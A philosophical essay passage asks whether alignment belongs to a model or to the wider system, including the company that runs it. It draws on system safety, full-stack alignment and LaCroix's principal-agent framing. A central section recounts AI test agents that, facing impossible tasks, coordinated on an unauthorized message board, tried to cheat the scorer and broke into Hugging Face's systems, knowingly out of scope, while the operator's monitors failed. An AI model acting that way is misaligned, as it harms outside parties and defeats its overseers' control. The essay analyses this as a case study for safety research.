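| xAI's review of prompt changes | No, it affects later answers | The service, assessed over time |
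| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No, it affects later models | Neither the product nor the service |

A different promise could belong in a different row. For example, if Anthropic had promised to withdraw a faulty model within a day, that would be part of how it runs the service, so it would belong in the same row as xAI's monitoring team.

The system prompt and the classifier are the easiest features to accept as parts of what we assess, but they only weakly support the constitutive claim, because they result from a company's decisions, while governance is how the company makes and checks those decisions. The vetting, monitoring and review are governance in the full sense, but they can plausibly be parts only of a service that includes the people who run it. A defender who relies on them therefore has to say that the service, rather than the model, is what is aligned or misaligned.

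## System safety and the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

The best argument for assessing a whole service, and not only its model, comes from system safety, the study of accidents in aircraft, hospitals and other complicated systems. Engineers in this field treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who operate and manage it. If alignment works the same way, the developer may be part of what we should call aligned or misaligned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents misbehaved and OpenAI failed to contain them, so we can use the case to see what would follow from treating the two failures as one.

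### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, set out its principles in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a railway signal that often breaks, but turns red whenever it does, is unreliable and still prevents collisions. Another signal might always show what the controller sets, but two trains could still collide if the controller set it wrongly. Similarly, Leveson wrote that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

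According to Leveson, accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep a system out of dangerous states. The physical design, the operators, the managers who set the operators' rules and the regulators who oversee the managers can all enforce these constraints. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the driver's role as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation, problems that replacing the driver would not have fixed.

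An analysis of this kind has roughly five steps:

1. Identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough.
2. Turn each hazard into a constraint on how people design or operate the system.
3. Decide who or what will enforce each constraint. This controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and an accurate model of how it works.
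4. Look for ways that control could fail. The controller might do something unsafe, omit a necessary action, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.
5. Keep checking once the system is running, through audits, investigations and reporting. Jens Rasmussen, another pioneer of the field, found that safety defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates.

Dobbe also recommends drawing the system's boundary to include the conditions related to accidents over which the designer has some control. The experimental tests for parthood require a boundary to start from, and this rule provides one. For a chatbot company, the boundary includes the safety team but not newspapers.

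However, the boundary depends on who applies the rule. A regulator controls more than a developer does, so it should draw a wider boundary around the same chatbot. The rule is sensible advice about what to examine, but it doesn't identify one system as the one that is truly aligned or misaligned.

### How the idea applies to AI

Dobbe defines an AI system as a combination of technical components, people and institutions. His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers might remove a measurable bias from the model's predictions, but police who already watch some neighbourhoods too closely would still make more arrests there. If the engineers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns. Nobody could find this problem by examining the original model alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same approach to the International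 AI Safety Report.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion from cases of misuse. A phishing email may contain only a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model isn't given. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. They recommend placing most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners.

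They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any context, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, adds that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

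Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider their own argument weaker for such cases. Leveson's approach suits the incident better because she developed it for accidents.

### What the agents did

ExploitGym is a set of cybersecurity tests in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tests in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

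Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

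Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

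Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon had a way to produce the hidden data without doing the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR used AI to classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

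| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

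OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, while METR thinks the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the motives, and METR didn't inspect its classifications in detail. The difference matters little for judging alignment, since agents with either motive were trying to cheat.

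The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

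METR called the attack a misalignment incident. The label is accurate if alignment is judged by OpenAI's instructions, regardless of how much damage the agents did.

### What OpenAI failed to contain

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The dates come from its blog post and from OpenAI's technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
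- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made that service crash. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and they closed the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents built a new message board the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
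- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, and a day later it connected this activity to the attack.

By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. It had disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

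Leveson's four requirements for a controller help explain why. OpenAI's staff had a way to act, because they could stop the tests. They couldn't observe the agents well, because the company ran these tests without its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Their model of the system was wrong, because the leaders handling the July crash didn't realize that agents were communicating with one another, although responders had found the message board in June. They also lacked clear rules on when to stop a run and who could do so. OpenAI failed to act when it let the June run continue, and it ended a precaution too soon when it resumed the tests on 7 July.

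Dobbe warns that hindsight makes such mistakes look more obvious than they were. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure what its models could do, and the agents got out in July through previously unknown weaknesses. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it learned from the incident.

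To contain its models better after the attack, OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that give them tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training the models themselves to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

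The company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The pause gave staff time to strengthen security and test for misbehaviour, but it didn't change the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

### Separating the two failures

Suppose another company had run identical agents on the same tasks, with its monitors switched on, and had stopped them on 10 July. Until then, those agents would have written the same messages and made the same plans as OpenAI's. Hugging Face would have escaped harm, but the agents would have been just as misaligned. Now suppose that OpenAI's agents had reported the impossible tasks and stopped. The weak sandbox and slow response would not have led to a breach that week, but OpenAI would have been just as badly prepared for one.

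The failures are separate, but one probably contributed to the other. OpenAI trained the internal model during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. It found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It says that training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. If staff had acted on what they saw in May, the model might have turned out better. OpenAI's findings are good evidence for the causal claim, although they come from its own investigation.

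OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. As with Grok's prompt, the difference comes from parts of the product, which another company could copy without copying how OpenAI is run.

The group of agents could also be the bearer of alignment. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm, paused, and then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. We have to look at both agents to explain what the first one did. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues more generally that aligned systems can form a harmful collective. But this group consisted entirely of AI agents, so someone can accept that a single model is too small to assess on its own without accepting that the bearer includes the company.

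### Does alignment work like safety?

The argument for attributing alignment to the whole system rather than the model is that safety belongs to the system, so alignment does too. Leveson's first lesson makes that inference doubtful. It contrasts a component's reliability with the whole system's safety, which assumes that the component has a property of its own. The natural version for AI is that an aligned model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe service. A misaligned model may do no harm if it is closely watched, and an aligned model may write a polite email that a criminal uses for phishing.

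If "aligned" meant what "safe" means in system safety, we would need another word for what the agents in July lacked. The system-safety analysis itself needs one because it places different constraints on the model and the staff. The model must stop when the task is impossible, and the staff must pause the run if they can't explain the alert. Someone has to assess the model separately to find out whether it meets its constraint.

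Even for safety, it isn't obvious that every institution belongs in the system. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagines a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard didn't exist but the rod were the same, most people would say that the car was equally safe, although using the rod would be less wise. The standard gives people a reason to trust the rod without being part of the car. This is close to the same-model test, with the standard in place of the company's governance.

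### The case for judging the deployed system

People usually rely on deployed systems rather than on a model alone. Hugging Face needed protection whether the agents were badly trained or OpenAI's staff were slow. A model also always runs with some instructions and tools, and the hundredfold difference shows how much a judgment about "the model" can depend on them. These are good reasons to treat the deployed system as something that can itself be aligned or misaligned, with its own target, such as "never let a test harm an outsider". OpenAI's system failed to meet that target in July, partly because of how the company was run.

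The choice can also affect who gets investigated. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people believe in model-level safety partly because it is convenient, since a company could then test a model, release it and accept liability only if the model's guarantees failed. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, all about the models and the test. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach or the planned remedies. Outsiders therefore examined the agents, but OpenAI provided the account of its own failures. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has.

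But alignment is harder to measure in a whole system, including the company's staff and procedures, than in a model alone. Testers can run a model thousands of times under the same conditions, which they can't do with an on-call team whose members change and learn. They would have to repeat the assessment whenever the company changed an important procedure, and they would learn little from it about a stolen copy of the model. METR used about 1,300 transcripts and roughly $400,000 in computing credits to study the agents alone. It thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

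Diagnosis also becomes harder, because "the system was misaligned" would be true whether the agents had attacked a third party or the staff had ignored an alarm. OpenAI couldn't learn from it whether to retrain the model or rewrite the on-call rules. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which they can answer only by considering the model separately from the people watching it. Anthropic assessed its models' alignment after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth. That was a fault in the company's search, regardless of what the assessment found about Claude.

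Someone who treats alignment as a property of the whole system can avoid much of this problem by reporting on the parts as well, but then needs a separate verdict on the model. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB similarly held Uber responsible for its poor safety culture without having to treat the driver's inattention as a property of the company.

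## The full-stack alignment proposal

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them, such as companies, markets and governments, at the same time, so that both serve what people value. Someone who supports this proposal can still fault a company and its software separately.

Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a bank's trading bot could follow the letter of every financial regulation while defeating the rules' purpose, as the bank hoped it would. Matching the bot more closely to the bank's intentions wouldn't help anyone else. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their operators or users can't guarantee good outcomes for society. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit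 had earlier drawn a similar distinction between an AI's direct alignment with its operator and its social alignment with everyone it affects.

### How a wish for connection becomes revenue

The "stack" is the series of systems between a person and the institutions that are supposed to serve them. Suppose someone joins a social network because they want close friendships. The program that recommends posts can't observe closeness, so it tracks engagement, such as clicks. The company counts how many people open the app each day, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. An evening of lonely scrolling improves all three numbers. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* adds that oversight bodies see only takedown requests and compliance reports, so they wouldn't notice the problem either. The institute is a small nonprofit where Edelman is a researcher.

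Edelman and colleagues give three reasons why such failures last. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as in the social network example. Second, shared goals become hard to express. When politicians focus on test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them and seldom discuss whether schools should produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, democratic correction takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

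The last reason fills a gap in the argument. Laws can restrain an operator without changing what the operator wants, so the harm a selfish operator might do doesn't by itself show that anyone has to align the operator. Edelman and colleagues also need the claim that ordinary regulation is too slow or too weak. That is plausible for some markets, but it depends on evidence about regulation, not on what alignment means.

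### Thick models of value

The full-stack alignment proposal includes a better way of recording what people care about. Economists and AI developers often record preferences, meaning which of two options someone chose. But a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Developers also write values down as text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If a student then asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't specify whether helping means answering, refusing or explaining the ideas.

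A thick model of value is a structured record with rules for what counts as a value or a norm. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman suggests testing whether such a model can express familiar values, such as different styles of honesty, but not a random phrase about flamingos, which anyone can type into a text box.

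One existing model treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In an earlier study, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult trusted people with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" and used it to find the values the group considered wisest.

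In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but it isn't evidence that an AI trained on the winning values would behave better, because the method doesn't include training one.

Another model, which Tan Zhi-Xuan helped develop, infers norms from behaviour that people's goals don't explain. Edelman's example is a robot entering a German sauna for the first time. It could guess what each visitor wants, notice when visitors don't act on those wishes, and work out the sauna's rules from those cases.

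Edelman and colleagues hope that thick models can provide a common language for the whole stack. The recommender, the company and the regulator would then all have information about whether users were making friends.

### Paying a company for what its users wanted

"Full-Stack Alignment" describes five applications: assistants that look after their users' values, agents that understand social norms, AI negotiators, markets, and democratic regulation. The market application is the most concrete example of how someone might align an institution.

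An AI company that charges $20 a month earns the same from a subscriber whether or not the chatbot improves that person's life. One customer is too small to negotiate a special contract, and measuring such improvements has been expensive. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, published in June 2025, proposes an AI agent that bargains for many customers at once. It would have five jobs:

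1. Ask customers what they hope to gain, and check later whether they gained it.
2. Group customers with similar aims, so that the group is worth a large company's attention.
3. Write a contract with a minimum and a maximum price, where the amount paid depends on the results. A confident supplier can accept a wider range.
4. Assign groups to suppliers according to their bids and past performance.
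5. Arrange finance or insurance for suppliers that have to wait for their money.

In the interview, Edelman imagined offering Anthropic a contract for 10,000 people who use Claude to learn or for personal growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract pays between $10 and $30 per person each month. A version of Claude that keeps people chatting but teaches them little might earn $14 per person, or $140,000 a month, while one that teaches them well might earn $26, or $260,000 a month. At a flat $20 per person, both versions would earn $200,000. Paying by results gives the company a financial reason to build the version that teaches well, which brings its interests closer to its users'.

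Some industries already pay for results. Airlines can buy engine maintenance under contracts where payment depends on whether the aircraft can fly, and cloud computing contracts can tie payment to uptime. Those results are much easier to measure than personal growth. The institute recognizes that suppliers might bribe customers to give good reports. A reader of the proposal pointed out that a gym can't control whether its members turn up or train properly.

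The intermediary is also an institution, and it could start serving its own interests. To prevent this, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposes that intermediaries be audited nonprofits that compete with one another and let outsiders inspect their assessments. These precautions are sensible, but they are ordinary governance, so the proposal moves part of the problem to a new organization. The institute planned a first trial with 200 people that summer, about social life rather than chatbots, and in August it was looking for people to test the app. In their December paper, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

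### Whether the institution becomes part of the model's alignment

Signing such a contract aligns a company better with its users and gives it a reason to improve the next version of its chatbot, but the current version's answers stay the same. This illustrates the causal claim that better incentives lead to better models.

Edelman and colleagues start from the premise that a perfectly aligned model can have a misaligned operator. This premise also separates the model from the institution, because that combination would be impossible if an operator's good conduct were part of what it means for a model to be aligned.

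A defender of the constitutive claim could object that the premise concerns alignment with the operator's intentions, whereas the project aims at alignment with what people value. Perhaps a model inside a bad institution can achieve the first but not the second. One of the paper's examples makes this doubtful. When a user wants to live more healthily, a good assistant finds out whether they want to enjoy being active or only to improve their test results. An assistant that did this would serve the user's values even if its owner cared only about the number of daily users. The owner would probably retrain it soon, but the owner would then be causing misalignment.

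In a footnote, Edelman and colleagues explain that by co-alignment they mean roughly "align at the same time". Aligning AI and institutions at the same time doesn't make institutional alignment part of what AI alignment means. The reason for the timing is also causal. In *Full Stack Alignment a Research Plan*, an undated draft from the same group, the Full Stack Alignment Task Force explains that misalignment at one layer creates pressures that spread to the others.

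Some passages in the paper come closer to the claim that institutions are part of what alignment means. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to be compatible with each other, as well as to fit human values. A change in the institution alone can end that compatibility. The pair would then no longer count as aligned, even though the model would match people's values as closely as before.

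The proposal's strongest claim is about norms. It says that a system aligned with human norms must not only represent what the norms require, but also have learned them in the right way: "the norm acquisition process must be related to actually normative practices". This resembles Ramsey's view that a true belief is knowledge only if it came from a reliable process. Suppose two robots behave identically in the sauna, but one learned the rules by watching visitors and the other happened to get the right rules from a bad guidebook. Read strictly, the claim implies that only the first is aligned with the sauna's norms.

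That would include part of a model's history in the definition of alignment, but not developer governance. The institution here is the community whose norms the robot learns, and a recklessly run company could build a robot that learns them by watching. Edelman and colleagues also have a practical reason for the condition, which is to exclude both mere trends and written principles that are too vague to function as norms. The condition belongs to one of four approaches they group together, and they don't apply it to how a company is run.

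The full-stack alignment paper also states that full-stack alignment "requires aligning the institutions that coordinate AI deployment". This follows from how the paper defines the project, and it doesn't imply that a model inside an unreformed institution is misaligned. The paper often uses the word "constitutive", but mostly to describe values that are part of living well rather than means to a further end.

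Other versions of the proposal use stronger language. Lowe, Edelman and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Full-Stack Alignment*, a workshop paper from earlier in 2025, that "AI alignment cannot be solved by focusing on a single system in isolation". But they also described a perfectly intent-aligned AI inside a misaligned institution, so they allowed the same separation between the AI's alignment and the institution's. The wording is strongest in the research plan and a second working draft, the Full Stack Alignment Task Force's *Co aligning AI Institutions*, which both state that even perfectly intent-aligned systems "will become misaligned" in institutions that conflict with human flourishing.

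For that to happen, something has to change. The institution might retrain the system, which would be causation. Or the writer might have switched targets from the operator's intentions to human flourishing, in which case the system may have been misaligned with human flourishing all along. The sentence would support the constitutive claim only if putting an unchanged model into a bad institution made it misaligned with an unchanged target. Neither draft argues for that, and the research plan's talk of spreading pressures favours the causal reading.

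### A version with three layers

In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) writes that full-stack alignment requires alignment at three connected layers: the AI system, the organization that deploys it, and the wider society. On this account, regulators should assess the organization's integrity as well as the model's safety.

Requiring three layers doesn't strengthen the original claim, because Edelman and colleagues' stack already runs from individual users to companies, markets and governments. If a degree requires passing three exams, a student who fails history doesn't get the degree, but their mathematics result stays the same. An exploitative business can likewise prevent full-stack alignment without making its model misaligned. Wa Nkongolo accepts that a model may behave as intended and still produce social harm. The paper's main hypothesis, that technical alignment is insufficient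 for legitimate governance, is about legitimacy, which is a different standard from alignment.

Wa Nkongolo goes further, changing both what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with. Instead of fitting machines to individual people, Wa Nkongolo proposes that society bring whole systems of people, organizations and technology into line with the common good. As in system safety, this means assessing something larger than the model, but Wa Nkongolo gives no argument that the model lacks an alignment of its own. The paper is also an unreliable guide to the original proposal. It attributes to that proposal the term "institutional safety", which doesn't appear in the December paper, and the source it cites for thick models of value is an article about designing AI hardware and software.

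### What the authors could reply

Edelman and colleagues could reply that they are proposing a joint project, not defining when a model is aligned. Someone who can't stop scrolling gains nothing from learning that the recommender is aligned with the company's wishes. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls the project a social vision and "not just a technical fix". If researchers use "alignment" only for models, they may neglect the institutions, much as Wei Dai feared that a narrow definition would make other urgent problems look less important. So "alignment" could be a good name for the whole project.

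I think this reply is fair, and nothing in the proposal requires the constitutive claim. "Public health" names a project that includes clean water and decent housing, but nobody infers from a city's bad housing that a particular resident is ill. "Full-stack alignment" can work the same way, as long as nobody infers from a badly run company that its model is misaligned. The proposal's method is a reason to avoid that inference, since it involves tracing a value through the stack to find where it was lost. If the social network chose the wrong measure of success, paying it for different results might help. If the recommender's representation of friendship didn't match what users meant by it, engineers would have to fix the recommender as well.

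## Two definitions in which institutions appear: LaCroix, and Gabriel and Keeling

Full-stack alignment is a project, so it can include institutions without making them part of what alignment means. A definition is a better place to look for the claim that they are part of the meaning. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, defines the alignment problem partly by what people can find out about an AI system, which often depends on the company that runs it. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling define the target of alignment by how people choose it. Under either definition, two identical models might seem to call for different judgments about alignment because of the institutions around them.

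### Delegating a task to an AI

LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal, such as a client, delegates a task to an agent, such as a lawyer, who may not do what the client wants. In the idealized theory, their goals can differ without causing trouble as long as both know the same things. A client who could see exactly how the lawyer spent each hour could write a contract that paid only for useful work. Even a lawyer who wants exactly what the client wants can let the client down by accident if one of them knows something the other doesn't.

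In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix treats a person as the principal and an AI system as the agent. On his definition, the alignment problem comes from people delegating tasks to AI systems, and it can arise whenever at least one of these conditions holds:

- (a) The AI's objective differs from what the principal really wants.
- (b) The principal and the AI have unequal information.

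LaCroix takes three kinds of unequal information from economics. In moral hazard, the principal can't observe what the agent is doing, as when engineers can't follow a model's internal workings. In adverse selection, the principal can't judge the agent before handing over the task, as when a hospital buys a model without knowing what data it learned from. In non-verifiability, nobody can confirm whether the work met the objective, even if the results are visible.

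LaCroix then describes three axes along which misalignment can arise: objectives, information and principals. He illustrates them with software that predicts crime, the example Dobbe used to show how a bias can return after engineers remove it.

The objectives axis concerns how well the software's goal matches the real one. The police want less crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but the police send 60 officers to one and 40 to the other, and each officer makes one arrest a month. The software counts 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second, so it recommends the same split again. The same thing happens every month, and the software never corrects the uneven split. If the police sent extra officers wherever arrests were highest, the gap would grow.

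The information axis concerns who can understand and check the software. Its developers may know that it relies on arrests, while the residents don't. The principals axis concerns whose interests count. The company, the police and the residents may want different things. The software affects the residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood most, but they have the least power to correct it.

Progress on one axis can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, if the developers start consulting residents, they may find it harder to write a single objective that suits everyone.

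### Two identical models, one of them secret

Two companies could supply identical copies of this software, with the same target, to two similar cities. One company lets outside auditors examine the model and its data, and the other keeps both secret. Residents of the second city know less about the software, so condition (b) holds more strongly there. Governance therefore appears in LaCroix's definition. The company's secrecy is even part of the information gap, because a gap in what people can find out consists partly of rules against showing them.

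But condition (b) concerns when a problem can arise, not when a system is aligned. If two people are selling identical used cars and only one lets a mechanic inspect theirs, a buyer has more reason to worry about the other car, even though both are in the same condition. LaCroix also presents this definition in a book, and Nyrup (2026) points out in a review of it, *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, that the definition "does not directly define what value (mis)alignment is". It identifies a class of problems by the conditions that give rise to them.

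LaCroix sometimes goes further than his formal definition. In his introduction, he writes that misalignment "emerges" whenever either condition holds, but in the definition he writes only that it "can arise". He also writes that a system with a perfect objective may "still fail to be aligned because its outputs cannot be effectively monitored or verified". Read literally, this implies that the secret software is less aligned than the audited copy, at least for the residents, which is the constitutive claim applied to one aspect of governance. One could also read it causally, as a warning that nobody will catch the system's mistakes.

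The literal reading has odd consequences. An auditor who published a favourable report would make the software more aligned without changing it, and if everyone lost the report, the software would become less aligned again. How aligned the software is would also depend on who was asking. Each company's engineers know their own copy equally well, so the copies would be equally aligned for the engineers and differ only for the residents.

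LaCroix might accept all this, because he thinks alignment comes in degrees and is always relative to some principal. But he would then need another word for what the auditor is trying to find out, which is whether the software serves the residents. The fact that an auditor has looked can't be part of the answer.

Much of the information axis also has little to do with how a company is run. LaCroix attributes part of the gap to the size and complexity of neural networks, which even their developers can't fully interpret, and giving auditors access wouldn't remove that part. Nyrup doubts the comparison with economics because a human agent usually knows more about their own work than the principal does, whereas an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour. In the case of the secret software, the company knows more, so the unequal information is between two groups of people.

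Nyrup suggests keeping the name "alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as part of a broader class of problems with delegating tasks to AI. The principals axis fits especially poorly when LaCroix uses it for harm to people who have nothing to do with the system. Nyrup imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but it is hard to see as a problem of delegation, because part of the injustice is that she was not involved in delegating anything.

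On Nyrup's view, the two copies of the policing software are equally aligned, and the audit is useful because it can reveal faults and lead to repairs. LaCroix thinks the usual division of alignment into a technical problem and a moral one covers only the objectives axis. But giving the broader class its own name would keep the other two axes in view without changing what "aligned" means.

### Governance as the "primary medium" of alignment

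LaCroix's boldest claim is that governance is "not an external constraint on alignment but its primary medium". His argument is that because misalignment can arise on any of the three axes, people can reduce it only through institutions that are able to regulate each one. He lists institutions for each axis, and we can compare them with the roles that an institution can play in a judgment about alignment:

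| Axis | Institutions LaCroix lists | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Safety review boards, regulators, standards bodies, liability rules | Causing the model to turn out one way or another |
| Information | Audits, transparency rules, incident reports | Providing evidence, which can lead to corrections |
| Principals | Public consultation, stakeholder representation, democratic oversight | Setting the target |

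None of these roles makes governance part of alignment itself. The argument is about remedies, and a remedy can require things that aren't part of the problem. A city may need a well-run water company to get clean drinking water, but whether the water is clean depends on what is in it.

"Alignment" can also mean either the work of aligning a system or the relation the work is meant to produce. "Translation" is ambiguous in the same way. Editors and deadlines are part of the work of translation, but whether the finished translation is faithful depends on the two texts. Governance may well be the medium in which people do the work of aligning AI, since someone has to choose the goals, check the results and hear complaints. LaCroix often seems to mean this work, as when he writes that alignment is "not an endpoint of technical control". If so, he has a good point about the work, but it doesn't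 follow that governance is part of the relation between a finished model and its target.

Elsewhere LaCroix's wording is plainly causal. His abstract describes alignment as an outcome "shaped by" how people specify objectives, how information is distributed and whose interests count. He writes that failures on the information and principals axes "arise from organisational incentives, resource asymmetries, and institutional secrecy". He also argues that a system's behaviour depends on who chose its objective and who can inspect it. This is often true over time, because inspectors can demand changes, but two identical copies of a system behave the same way today regardless of who can inspect them. The reasons he gives for "primary medium" are mostly about causes and remedies, though the phrase itself sounds constitutive.

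One of LaCroix's examples also supports this view. He thinks systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, are comparatively easy to align because their task is narrow, their objective is easy to formalize, and few people have conflicting interests in them. This explanation doesn't mention how DeepMind makes or checks its decisions. LaCroix could reply that governance becomes more important as systems become more general and affect more people, which he calls the scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is to achieve rather than what alignment means.

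LaCroix has a stronger case when he replaces the question "Is the system aligned?" with "Is the system aligned enough?" He argues that nobody can measure misalignment precisely when the goal is complex, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governance can change that decision even if the model stays the same. For example, a company that can withdraw a faulty model within an hour might reasonably release it, while a slower company should hold back the same model because it needs a higher degree of alignment before release.

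### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Keeling are more concerned with the target. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) makes two objections to the usual targets, such as people's intentions or the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. The first is that they are incomplete, because they don't give an AI enough guidance when it affects several people in many different settings. The second is that they rest on the wrong kind of justification, because they don't take seriously that people who disagree about values are owed a justification for how an AI system affects them.

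A housing office might use a model to rank applications. One applicant has waited longest and another has a sick child. An instruction to be helpful and honest doesn't settle who comes first, and the applicant ranked lower will want to know why. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the model should follow principles that come from a fair process.

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is one candidate for such a process. People choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. In the housing case, they would choose the rules without knowing whether they were the person who had waited longest or the parent of the sick child. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that people widely regard the resulting choice as fair because the method gives nobody an unfair advantage. Gabriel had earlier proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI.

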